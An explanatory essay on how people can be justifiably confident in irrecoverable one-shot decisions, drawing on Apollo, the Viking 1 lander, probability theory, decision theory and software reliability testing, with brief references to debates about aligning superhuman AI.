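# Justified confidence in high-stakes decisions when only one attempt is possible

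## What it means to have only one attempt

Some decisions allow only one attempt, and if it fails, nobody can correct the mistake and try again. Landing a space probe is usually such a decision, as is using a new weapon for the first time or running an experiment that might harm everyone. Engineers and philosophers have asked how anyone can be confident of success in these cases, since people ordinarily become confident by trying, failing, fixing the problem and trying again.

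The six crews that landed on the Moon between 1969 and 1972 each faced a decision of this kind when they left. Yates writes in *Challenger* that their only way off was the small 16-kilonewton engine in the upper half of the lunar module. A veteran of the programme recalled in an account published by NASA that weight limits ruled out a second engine. Nobody could test-fly a crew's module beforehand, because Grumman built each one by hand for a single flight. Charlie Duke of Apollo 16, quoted in Literary Hub's *What If We Got Stuck on the Moon?*, thought liftoff was probably the most anxious moment of the flight, because the crew had little to do in the last fifteen minutes before it except wonder what would happen if the engine did not work.

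In this report, an *attempt* is the whole undertaking whose failure nobody can undo, such as the ascent from the Moon, but not the firing of a test engine on the ground. An *irrecoverable failure* is one after which the people concerned cannot try again. The same failure can be irrecoverable for some people but not others. A dead engine would have been irrecoverable for two astronauts but, very probably, recoverable for NASA. *Trial and error* means acting, observing what fails, correcting it and acting again. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. *Justified confidence* is a high credence that the available evidence and reasoning support, whether or not things then turn out well. *Calibration* is the match between stated credences and results. If a well-calibrated person gives many statements a credence of 0.9, about nine in ten of them prove true.

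### Irrecoverable, unrehearsed and likely to fail

Calling something a single attempt claims that failure would be irrecoverable. People often also assume that nobody can learn anything useful beforehand and that failure is likely, but these are separate claims. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, by Joe Carlsmith, uses everyday and far-fetched cases to distinguish the three. It addresses the debate over whether people will get only one attempt at aligning superhuman AI (making its aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend), but the distinctions apply to any subject.

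Carlsmith defines a "critical try" broadly on purpose. Any action that rests on an assumption is a critical try with respect to that assumption if a failure that counts as critical would follow from the assumption being false. By this definition, people make critical tries all day. For example, someone who sips from a newly bought bottle of water assumes that it contains no deadly poison, and if that assumption is false, they will die and cannot learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about the sip because poison is so improbable.

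In Carlsmith's next case, someone plans a small experiment near a supervolcano. Unlike a sip of water, this kind of experiment is new. If it somehow triggered an eruption that killed everyone, no one would be left to learn from it. Carlsmith stipulates that the existing evidence makes such an eruption extremely unlikely. So even without a previous attempt, and even though failure would be final, the risk may be negligible because evidence about volcanoes bears on it.

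The moon landing shows that people can learn a great deal before an attempt they cannot repeat. Carlsmith observes that they do so by working in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough. For example, engineers testing the ascent engine on the ground set off an explosive charge inside the combustion chamber to see whether the engine would return to steady burning. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, it did not, and structural damage followed, but the engineers could still fix the problem. They also found faults without firing the engine. In *Lunar Landing Nightmares*, Schaefer recalls weekly staff meetings at Grumman where an engineer would sometimes point out a single fault that neither the backup systems nor the astronauts could survive. Armstrong and Aldrin even ran a small test during the attempt itself. Smithsonian magazine recounts that, back in the cabin, they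 spread lunar soil on top of the ascent engine and watched for smouldering while they let the pressure rise, ready to stop if they saw any.

Other projects may not offer rehearsals as good as these. Carlsmith takes the core of the worry about AI to be that lower-stakes settings will not teach enough, and he points out that this claim needs its own argument because it does not follow from the finality of failure. The finality of failure also does not make success difficult. Someone who never wants an upset stomach from bottled water needs the first bottle to be good, along with every later one, but that requirement is easy to meet.

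A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay proposed a narrower definition, in which a first critical try involves a novel process that people can choose to start but are unlikely to stop once it is going badly. The process must also have a significant chance of going badly, and the odds of catastrophe must increase greatly if it does. This definition is useful because it covers cases in which people could stop but will not. However, the broader usage is better because it leaves open how likely failure is.

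### Repeatable parts in a whole that is not

Most large undertakings contain small steps that people can repeat, but that doesn't mean they can recover if the whole undertaking fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, calls this mistaken inference a fallacy of composition, the error of assuming that a whole has the properties of its parts. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, his ultimate subject.) His example is a start-up that makes athletic shoes. Its designers can throw away a bad shoe and make a better one, but its founders can't do the same with the company, because it has one stock of money and one launch.

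Suppose the shoe firm can pay for five designs, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of selling well. The probability that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, compared with 70 per cent if the firm could pay for only one. The firm can therefore retry designs, but it still has only one attempt at staying in business, because it has no money for a sixth design if the first five fail. If the designs would all fail for the same reason, such as shops refusing to stock an unknown brand, the retries don't help and the probability of failure returns to 70 per cent. Each failed design also uses up money needed for the next. Yudkowsky calls the end of this process ruin, a gambling term for losing the whole bankroll and having nothing left to bet.

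Sometimes a mistake disables the means of correcting it. NASA's Viking 1 lander, on Mars, could receive new software by radio, so engineers could repair some faults from Earth. As Yudkowsky tells the story, on November 11, 1982, they sent an update meant to protect the ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including one to fix the antenna. The engineers tried to guess where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

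Yudkowsky is right that having recoverable steps in a project does not show that the project itself is recoverable. But his opponents in such arguments are often right that these steps can be good evidence that the project is less likely to fail, as they were for the shoe company with five designs instead of one. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the errors that matter will show up in the steps that allow a correction, and early enough to make one.

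### What a probability means for an event that happens once

A 17 per cent risk is easy to understand for a thousand shoe companies, but it is less clear what the number describes when there is only one. On the simplest frequency theory, a probability is the share of actual cases in which something happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that, on this theory, a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, who defined probability through infinite sequences of trials, accepted that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning.

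In 1878, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce illustrated the difficulty with a thought experiment. A man must draw one card from one of two packs. One pack has twenty-five red cards and one black card, and the other has twenty-five black cards and one red card. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery, so he cannot draw again. He should clearly choose the pack with more red cards, but Peirce had trouble explaining why. Peirce thought that probability belongs to a kind of inference, and that it is the proportion of cases in which that kind of inference leads to the truth as people keep using it. A single draw gives only one result, red or black, so it has no such proportion. If the man chooses the mostly red pack and draws its one black card, he can tell himself that he acted reasonably, but Peirce questioned what comfort that would give him.

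Peirce began his answer by extending the problem from a single choice to a whole life, which contains only a finite number of risks and so is itself a kind of single case. Even a careful gambler or insurance company that keeps taking risks long enough will meet a ruinous run of losses. The long run that makes sense of probability must therefore extend beyond any one person, and Peirce concluded that a reasoner must identify his interests with those of an unlimited community. Someone who cared equally about every such draw, whoever made it, would want everyone to choose the red pack. The man in the example reasons well if he chooses as that person would, even if he is not that selfless himself.

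Peirce's answer is odd, because a man who cares about nobody else still seems to have a good reason to choose the red pack. It is also weakest for the gravest single attempts, because an experiment that destroyed the community would also destroy the long run. Peirce saw no reason to think that humanity would last for ever, and asked only for the hope that it might. By 1910 he held instead that the probability of a die landing a certain way is a property of the die, a "would-be" comparable to a person's habit. A die could have that property even if it were thrown only once.

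The more common modern solution for single events is to read the probability as a credence, or degree of confidence. The man is about 96 per cent confident of a red card from the red pack (25 divided by 26) and about 4 per cent confident of one from the other pack, and he acts on the difference. Theorists have used bets to explain what such a number measures. A credence of 0.96 in red means that one would regard 96 pence as a fair price, to buy or to sell, for a ticket that pays a pound if the card is red. Bets also show why credences should obey the rules of probability. Someone who would pay 60 pence for a pound if a probe lands safely, and another 60 pence for a pound if it does not, spends £1.20 to collect £1 whatever happens. When the stakes are final, the bets need to be imaginary because the winner may be unable to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in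 Britain who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world had ended, when he could not have collected the money.

Consistency of this sort is a weak requirement, since even wild beliefs can be consistent. Frank Ramsey, who worked out much of the theory of credence in the 1920s, also judged a belief by the habit that produced it. If someone tends to infer that yellow toadstools are unwholesome, the best credence for that inference is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. This match between credence and frequency is called calibration, and it provides a standard for judging credences about single events. One landing is not enough to test a credence of 0.9, but people can check whether the many statements an engineer makes with that credence, about many different things, come true nine times in ten. Psychologists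 have run such checks, and the results bear on how far to trust expert judgement.

Calibration still requires choosing which cases to count. A man's chance of living to eighty could be estimated from the survival rate among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and these rates will differ. This is the *reference class problem*. For the ascent engine, one might count all rocket engines, all engines that burn the same propellants, or all engines that have lifted a crew off the Moon. The more closely a class resembles the case being judged, the fewer members it has, and the last of these classes had none before Apollo 11.

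Treating probabilities as credences does not remove the need to choose a reference class. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat probabilities for individual patients as credences to avoid several difficulties, but Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that Fuller had mistaken the real issue and left it unsolved. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), divides the problem in two. The first is what *the* probability of an event really is, and he argues that this problem goes away once we accept that every probability is relative to some condition. The second, which he concedes remains, is which condition should guide a person's beliefs and decisions, and this is the practical problem for someone with only one attempt.

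### Evidence, chance and ignorance

Evidence changes credences by Bayes' rule. Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence. The new credence in H, once E is known, is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H) is the credence before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence overall. Suppose engineers have a credence of 0.10 that a valve in a lander has a hidden defect. They have a test that exposes 80 per cent of defective valves and passes every sound one, and the valve passes. A defective valve had a 0.2 chance of passing, which contributes 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02; a sound valve was certain to pass, which contributes 0.90. The credence in a defect falls to 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2 per cent. If the test resembles real use so poorly that it exposes only 20 per cent of defects, the same pass leaves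 the credence at 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8 per cent. How much people learn before an attempt thus depends on how probable it was that the rehearsal would have revealed the fault.

The remaining 2 per cent describes what the engineers do not know about the valve, which is already either sound or defective. Whether a particular radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, however, is a matter of chance on the usual understanding of physics, and no further inspection of the atom would help. Engineers call uncertainty from ignorance *epistemic* and uncertainty from chance *aleatory*. Where people know the chance of an event and have no better information, their credence should equal that chance, a rule that the philosopher David Lewis named the Principal Principle.

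Carlsmith uses the difference to correct the phrase "we have to get it right". If the evidence about the volcano experiment were murkier, the scientists might think there was a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Every way of doing the experiment might in fact be safe, so survival would not necessarily depend on the team's skill. Going ahead would still be unacceptable, because the scientists would not know that every way was safe.

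The two kinds of uncertainty also imply different probabilities over repeated runs. If each run of the experiment carried an independent 10 per cent chance of disaster, ten runs would all end safely only about 35 per cent of the time. If the 10 per cent instead reflects ignorance about a fixed fact, whether the volcano is susceptible, the credence that all ten runs will be safe is 90 per cent. The probability of disaster on the first run is 10 per cent in both cases, but waiting to study the volcano would be useful only if the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

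Justified confidence in a single attempt depends on how probable success is and on how much knowledge supports that estimate. Peirce argued that a belief needs a separate number for each. He imagined someone who draws beans from a bag, returning each one, to judge the colour of a bean hidden under a thimble. After one white bean and one black, the chance that the hidden bean is black seems about even. After a thousand draws, half of them black, the chance still seems about even, but now there is good reason to rely on the estimate.

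### Whether proof is the only alternative to trial and error

The *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion among people interested in AI safety, considered whether people need something like a mathematical proof when they cannot use trial and error on the attempt itself. One participant had noticed a widespread belief that powerful AI requires "proof-level guarantees", and split it into two claims. The normative claim is that building such a system without a guarantee would be irresponsible, given the stakes. The empirical claim is that running one without a guarantee would make catastrophe nearly inevitable. The participant was unsure of the normative claim but rejected the empirical one, because people become confident of many things without proof, and sometimes without trial and error either. For example, the participant boards flights successfully without a proof that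 the plan will work or a series of failed attempts. The participant thought the best objection concerned adversaries, since in computer security it seems somewhat true that only a proof gives confidence against someone searching for a weakness.

Another participant agreed that people underrate these other sources of confidence, but argued that nobody knows which principles of reasoning explain why they work. Without that explanation, the participant said, people do not know that their confidence is justified, even about boarding a flight, and they may feel sure while being badly wrong. The participant also suggested that informed people disagree so much about AI because they start with different views of how far to trust informal reasoning on such an unfamiliar subject.

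The standard in the reply is too high to apply generally. People were justified in expecting bread to nourish them long before anyone could explain nutrition, because the expectation had an excellent record. But flights have a record too, which limits what the flight example can prove. Travellers have boarded an enormous number of flights, airlines have changed their procedures after things went wrong, and a passenger who misses one flight can usually take another. The passenger is relying on other people's trial and error. A first attempt of a new kind has no such record, so the case for trusting a way of reasoning about it has to rest on whatever evidence that reasoning does use.

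## How the stakes set the confidence required

How confident people need to be before an attempt depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose that success would bring a benefit B, failure would bring a loss L, and not trying would bring neither. If q is the failure probability, going ahead has an expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) of

(1 − q) × B − q × L

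This is positive only if

q < B / (B + L)

When the benefit (B) and the loss (L) are equal, the highest acceptable probability of failure is 50 per cent. If B is 1 and L is 10,000, it is 1/10,001, or about 0.01 per cent, so people need to be at least 99.99 per cent confident of success. An engineer who is 99 per cent confident, which is enough for most purposes, would accept a failure probability a hundred times too high. Only the ratio of L to B matters, and when it is this large, someone who underestimates the loss by a factor of ten will accept about ten times too much risk.

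Doing nothing can also cause a loss. If that loss is K, going ahead is worthwhile when q is below (B + K) / (B + L). The Apollo crews would have lost little by staying home, so they needed great confidence in the ascent engine before they left. Once they were on the Moon, staying meant death. K was then as large as L, which raised the threshold to 1, so they should have fired the engine however small its chance of working.

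### Inductive risk

*Inductive risk* is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that it brings ethical values into science itself. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner thought this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

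Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report probabilities, leaving the decisions to others. The same hypothesis can matter to decisions with different stakes. A batch of a drug might go to children or to laboratory animals, for example, and no single level of confidence would suit both. In a space mission, the engineers would report q, and whoever was responsible for the mission would compare it with B / (B + L).

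Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has still made a value judgement. This is unconvincing as it stands, because someone can be 70 per cent confident of rain without first accepting a hypothesis about that number. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. Whatever scientists privately believe, they still have to choose what to tell the public, for example whether to give a single figure or a wide range.

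Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists also make such choices much earlier, when they decide what counts as evidence. One of her examples was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue at different times disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancer risks overregulation, while not counting them risks harm to health. Any probability scientists later report will reflect that choice. Douglas's later paper *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* opposes the view that science should be free of values.

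Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good aim, because it lets people with different stakes use the same estimate. But it requires scientists to disclose how they handled the borderline cases. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the handling of a few such cases could determine whether an attempt goes ahead.

### Whether stakes affect knowledge or only action

Some philosophers think that the stakes affect what people know, as well as what they should do. The usual examples are the *bank cases*, which Keith DeRose introduced and Jason Stanley later adapted. A couple want to deposit a cheque on a Friday afternoon, but the queues are long. One of them remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If little depends on the cheque, it seems right to say that they know the bank will be open the next day. If they will miss a crucial payment unless they deposit the cheque by then,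 it seems more natural to say that they don't know and should check, even though their evidence is the same.

Stanley concluded that whether someone knows something depends partly on what is at stake for them. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defended a similar view, arguing that if people know something, they can rely on it when they decide what to do. On their view, the couple with the crucial payment cannot rely on the bank being open, so they do not know that it will be. DeRose argued instead that the couple's knowledge stays the same, but the standard people have in mind when they use the word "know" becomes stricter.

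The more traditional view is that the stakes affect only what people should do. The couple may know that the bank will be open and still have good reason to make sure. On Stanley's view, a letter about a payment could make the couple stop knowing the bank's opening hours, even if it told them nothing about the bank. The traditional view avoids this odd consequence, but it implies that the couple could truthfully say "I know it will be open, but I need to check", which sounds almost contradictory.

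People can decide well about an attempt without settling this dispute. If the threshold is a credence of 0.9999 and the engineers have a credence of 0.99, they should not go ahead, whether or not they know that the system will work. The cases do show why "we know it works" is a poor answer before a grave decision. The speaker may be using a standard that suits ordinary decisions, and if they gave their credence as a number, others could compare it with the threshold.

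### Whether expected value applies to a choice made once

The threshold is based on the assumption that people should choose by expected value. A common defence of this assumption is that if someone repeats the same gamble many times, and the results are independent, the average result will very probably be close to the expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* raises the objection that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times at most, so it is unclear why facts about repeated gambles should guide those choices. The same objection applies to Peirce's man, who draws only one card.

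The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), described a colleague who would bet only if he could have a long run. Samuelson had offered some people at lunch a bet on one toss of a coin, in which they would win $200 if their chosen side came up and lose $100 if it did not. The colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but he offered to take a hundred such bets. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall, as Stefánsson notes in *Is risk aversion irrational?*

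Samuelson thought his colleague had misunderstood the law of large numbers. Extra bets make an overall loss less likely, but they also raise the largest possible loss, in this case from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility (how much they value an outcome, rather than how much money it brings) must refuse the series if they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. The proof works backwards from the last bet. Whatever happened in the first ninety-nine tosses, the colleague would rather not bet on the hundredth, so he should prefer ninety-nine bets to a hundred. The same reasoning removes the ninety-ninth bet, and so on until none is left.

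Samuelson wrote that the colleague should instead have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. Together they have the same expected gain as the original bet, $50, and the same largest possible loss, $100, but the chance of losing anything falls from a half to about 1 in 2,300. Insurers reduce risk in a similar way, by dividing it among many owners. Investors could share the cost of a lost space probe, but sharing does not help with an experiment that might harm everyone, because there is nobody outside the danger to share it with.

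Stefánsson reports that Benartzi and Thaler took the theorem to show that refusing the single bet is irrational, since the series is so attractive. Lola Lopes thought it plainly sensible to refuse one bet and accept a hundred, so she took the theorem as evidence against expected utility theory.

Stefánsson traces the disagreement to the premise that people who would rather not add a bet, however the earlier bets turn out, should prefer the package without it. Someone who cares about the risk of the whole package can reject this premise. One bet has a 50 per cent chance of losing money, but two have only a 25 per cent chance, because a win and a loss together leave the bettor $100 ahead. The second bet therefore makes the package safer, even for someone who would refuse it after seeing the result of the first. Stefánsson concludes that aversion to risk can be rational.

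Another defence of expected utility does not depend on repetition. Mathematicians have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if they were maximising expected utility, even if they choose only once. This defence depends on whether rational people's preferences must satisfy those axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as controversial.

Lara Buchak's alternative, *risk-weighted expected utility*, replaces one of the axioms with weaker conditions. People who follow it can give extra weight to the worse outcomes. For an attempt that can only succeed or fail, the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion article on rivals to expected utility reduces to

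−L + r(1 − q) × (B + L)

Here −L is the value of failure, B + L is the improvement that success would bring, and r(x) is the weight given to an improvement that has probability x. If r(x) = x, the result is the ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person might use r(x) = x², which gives an even chance of an improvement a weight of a quarter instead of a half. If the colleague used this function and valued every dollar equally, the single bet would be worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25 to him and the hundred bets about $4,150, so he could consistently refuse the single bet and accept the hundred.

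With the same function, and with a benefit of 1 and a loss of 10,000, the highest acceptable failure probability falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20,000. This is a modest change for someone so averse to risk. Misjudging the size of the loss could easily matter more than the choice between the two theories.

The encyclopedia lists several objections to theories like Buchak's, including that people who follow them may choose inconsistently over time and may turn down free information. Turning down free information would be a serious fault before a single attempt, when information is most valuable. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that under commonly held assumptions, Buchak's theory and expected utility give nearly the same advice to people who consider their choices over time together. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies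 that such arguments do not defeat theories that allow for risk aversion. Even if Thoma is right about ordinary choices, the two theories could still disagree about an attempt whose stakes are much larger than everything else in a life, because other choices could not average out its result.

### Ruin

Long-run arguments are least reliable when one failure ends the run. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* describes a gambler who can bet repeatedly on a coin toss. Heads returns three times the stake and tails loses it. If the gambler values each pound equally, betting everything maximises expected utility every time. A gambler who starts with £1 and always bets everything has an expected wealth of about £58 after ten rounds. But this average comes from a 1 in 1,024 chance of having £59,049, and in every other case the gambler has nothing and cannot bet again.

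A gambler who stakes only a quarter of the money each time does much better in a typical run. Heads multiplies the total by 1.5 and tails by 0.75, so one of each increases it by 12.5 per cent. The gambler gives up some expected wealth to be able to keep betting.

The loss L from an irrecoverable failure must therefore include everything that people could have done afterwards. If a project brings a benefit of 1 each year and people could rebuild it, they might lose little from a failure in its first year. If the failure would instead end ten thousand years of similar benefits, L is about 10,000. Risks that are acceptable once can also accumulate. Someone who takes ten thousand independent risks of death, each 1 in 10,001, has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all.

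Treating ruin as a very large but finite loss lets people compare options that all carry some risk of ruin. Some people would instead treat ruin as infinitely bad. If the loss L is infinite, the threshold is zero, so no benefit could justify any risk of ruin. This gives no useful advice when every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of it.

### Checking, waiting and keeping a choice open

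Even when the failure probability is below the threshold, it may be better to wait. The expected value of going now can be written as B − q(B + L). If waiting costs c and lowers the failure probability to q′, the expected value becomes B − q′(B + L) − c. Waiting is therefore better than going now if

q − q′ > c / (B + L)

With a benefit (B) of 1 and a loss (L) of 10,000, a delay that reduces the payoff by half the benefit (c = 0.5), whatever the outcome, is worthwhile if it lowers the failure probability by more than about 1 in 20,000. If the failure probability starts above the threshold for acting, waiting must also be better than giving up, which is true only if the failure probability after the delay (q′) is below (B − c) / (B + L).

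Waiting helps only if people use the time well, for example by checking for flaws. The calculation for the lander's valve has a general form. If a system has a flaw with probability p, and a check finds an existing flaw with probability d and never rejects a sound system, a pass lowers the probability of a flaw to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 0.1 and d is 0.9, the result is 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1 per cent. The check makes a flaw about nine times less likely, but if the flaw would certainly cause failure, the risk is still about 110 times the threshold for a loss of 10,000. A single check would have to find more than 99.9 per cent of such flaws to bring the risk below the threshold. Passing four 90 per cent checks would also be enough, but only if each check had a 90 per cent chance of finding a flaw that the others missed.

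People can use what they learn only if they have not already committed themselves. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point in 1974 about land that a developer could either build on or preserve. Preserved land can be developed later, but in their model developed land cannot be restored. A developer who expects to learn more about what the land is worth therefore has an extra reason to wait, because building now gives up the chance to act on that information. Economists call the value of keeping that chance *option value*, and it exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

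Comparing going now only with never going can miss a better plan. Suppose the benefit is 1, the loss is 20 and the probability of a fatal flaw is 4 per cent. That probability is below the threshold of 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, so going now is better than never going, with an expected value of 0.16. But if people can first run a check that finds 90 per cent of flaws, and cancel if it finds one, they will succeed 96 per cent of the time and fail 0.4 per cent of the time, for an expected value of 0.96 − 0.08 = 0.88. The check adds 0.72 to the expected value, so it is worth running if the time and resources it uses are worth less than that. The advantage disappears if waiting would also end the opportunity, as when a spacecraft misses its launch window.

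### When the means of repair fails

Engineers can keep some options open after launch by building a spacecraft that accepts new commands. Viking 1's engineers did so, but lost the lander when their battery update overwrote the antenna's pointing settings. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that three of the four batteries had lost much of their capacity by January 1982, and that the engineers consulted specialists before sending the update. He dates the update to 19 November, while NASA and Yudkowsky give 11 November.

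One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the antenna that also sent signals to Earth. So when the antenna pointed the wrong way, the engineers could no longer send commands or see what the lander was doing. In January they had installed a backup that would make the lander transmit automatically if it received no commands for about two months. But they had planned the backup for a failed receiver, and it relied on the same antenna settings to aim the signal at Earth.

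The usual checks were also poorly suited to this error. Mudgway describes how staff at a ground station loaded commands by hand and another team verified the pattern of bits before transmission. This could catch a command entered incorrectly, but it had almost no chance of catching a correctly entered command that would overwrite the wrong memory. In the formula above, d would be close to zero, and a pass would leave the probability of that flaw almost unchanged.

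The engineers tried for months to recover the lander but never regained contact. They used an old simulation to work out where the antenna would point if the computer read the battery settings as angles, and sent commands at high power, hoping a weak signal would get through. They also wrote software to send longer sequences than the staff could enter by hand, and tried to drive the antenna to its limits so the computer could find its position again. In April 1983, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* that contact was probably impossible, though engineers would still listen on 5 May for the first automatic transmission.

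Sending the update was therefore itself an attempt. If it worked, the batteries would last longer, but a failure could end a mission that the engineers hoped to continue until 1994. Leaving the ageing batteries alone also had a downside, so it may have been right to send some update. But because the engineers could not count on being able to send a correction, they needed enough confidence in the update to justify risking the whole mission. Yudkowsky, writing about whether people could correct a superhuman AI as they went along, compares such a repair system to an aeroplane's wings, which hold up the plane's weight but do not remove it.

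NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, after a faulty update in June 2006. Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure* reports that a staff mistake in the update eventually caused the orbiter to lose battery power. A review board found that staff had followed the standard procedures, but that these were not good enough to catch the error. The orbiter kept working until November, so months of apparently normal operation had not shown that the update was safe.

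## How many failure-free tests a low failure rate demands

The number of failure-free tests a system needs depends on the failure probability that people want to rule out. Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every use, independently of its other uses. The probability that it works n times in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If that number is small, a system with a failure probability of p or more would probably have failed during the run, so a run without failures is evidence that the real failure probability is lower than p.

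To claim a failure probability below p with confidence c, testers need a run so long that a system at p would complete it with a probability of only 1 − c. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − c and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. When p is small, n is about 3/p for 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/p for 99 per cent.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, testers need 2,995 tests without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, they need 4,603. If the system fails once during testing, they need about 4,740 tests in all for 95 per cent confidence. For systems that run continuously, testers count hours instead of uses. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion, takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 340,000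 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

Confidence here means that a system worse than claimed would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the tests. It is not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose that 1 in 100 systems never fails and the other 99 each fail on average once in a thousand uses. All of the perfect systems will pass 2,995 tests, but so will about 5 per cent of the others, so a system that passes has only about a 17 per cent chance of being perfect.

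### Aviation software

Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), worked out what such numbers mean for software that controls aircraft and other life-critical systems. A program does not wear out, and it makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input in the same state. But nobody can predict when the inputs that trigger a mistake will arrive, so engineers still need probabilities to describe its failures in use. According to the paper, the usual requirement for such systems was a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.

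A system that just meets a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight will run for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers with one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for one failure. The wait would be 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Failure-free testing would take three times as long to give 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the requirement. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

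Testers can save time if a system rarely receives inputs and each test runs quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the million years shrink to about 16 months. This does not help with flight control, because the software handles ten or more inputs per second in flight, and checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

### Why repairs do not shorten the wait

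Developers usually repair the faults they find, so a program should improve during testing. A *reliability growth model* uses the record of failures and repairs to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth.

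On the experimenters' fitted trend, each further repair divided that program's failure probability by about four and made the next fault take about four times as long to find. To meet the requirement for a ten-hour flight, with ten inputs per second, the program could fail on only about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. Developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last fault would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, assuming the trend continued far beyond the observed data.

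The same diminishing returns appear in working systems. In a command and control system described in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000), the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the predicted average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so later repairs remove faults that cause failures less often. In data that Edward Adams collected on IBM software, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

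For one product in the table of Adams's data that Littlewood reproduces, the rarest third of the faults would cause less than 1 per cent of the failures, while the most frequent 0.7 per cent would cause about 40 per cent. Testing and repair can therefore make a bad program moderately reliable quite quickly, but they are much worse at removing the rare faults that matter when the requirement is one failure in a billion hours. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, confuses the number of faults with the number of failures they cause when inferring from Adams's data that testing finds the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures.

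Littlewood thought the last repair raised a more serious objection in safety-critical work. It might introduce a new fault, as Viking 1's battery update did, and the earlier trend puts no limit on how bad that fault could be. His cautious solution was to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free tests since the repair. But then the formula for failure-free tests applies again, with n restarting at zero.

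### From a clean record to a credence

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a Bayesian argument for the same limit in 1993. In Littlewood's later summary, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running another t hours. This assumes almost no prior knowledge of the failure rate.

Suppose that every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand. A system with a rate of λ failures per hour survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so a clean run makes high rates much less credible than low ones. Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over the rates that remain credible gives

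t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half. To be 99 per cent confident that the next ten hours will be free of failure, we need 990 failure-free hours, and for the chance of failure in those ten hours to be one in a billion, we need about 10 billion. For a system used on separate occasions, the corresponding chance of failure on the next use, after n successes, is 1/(n + 2).

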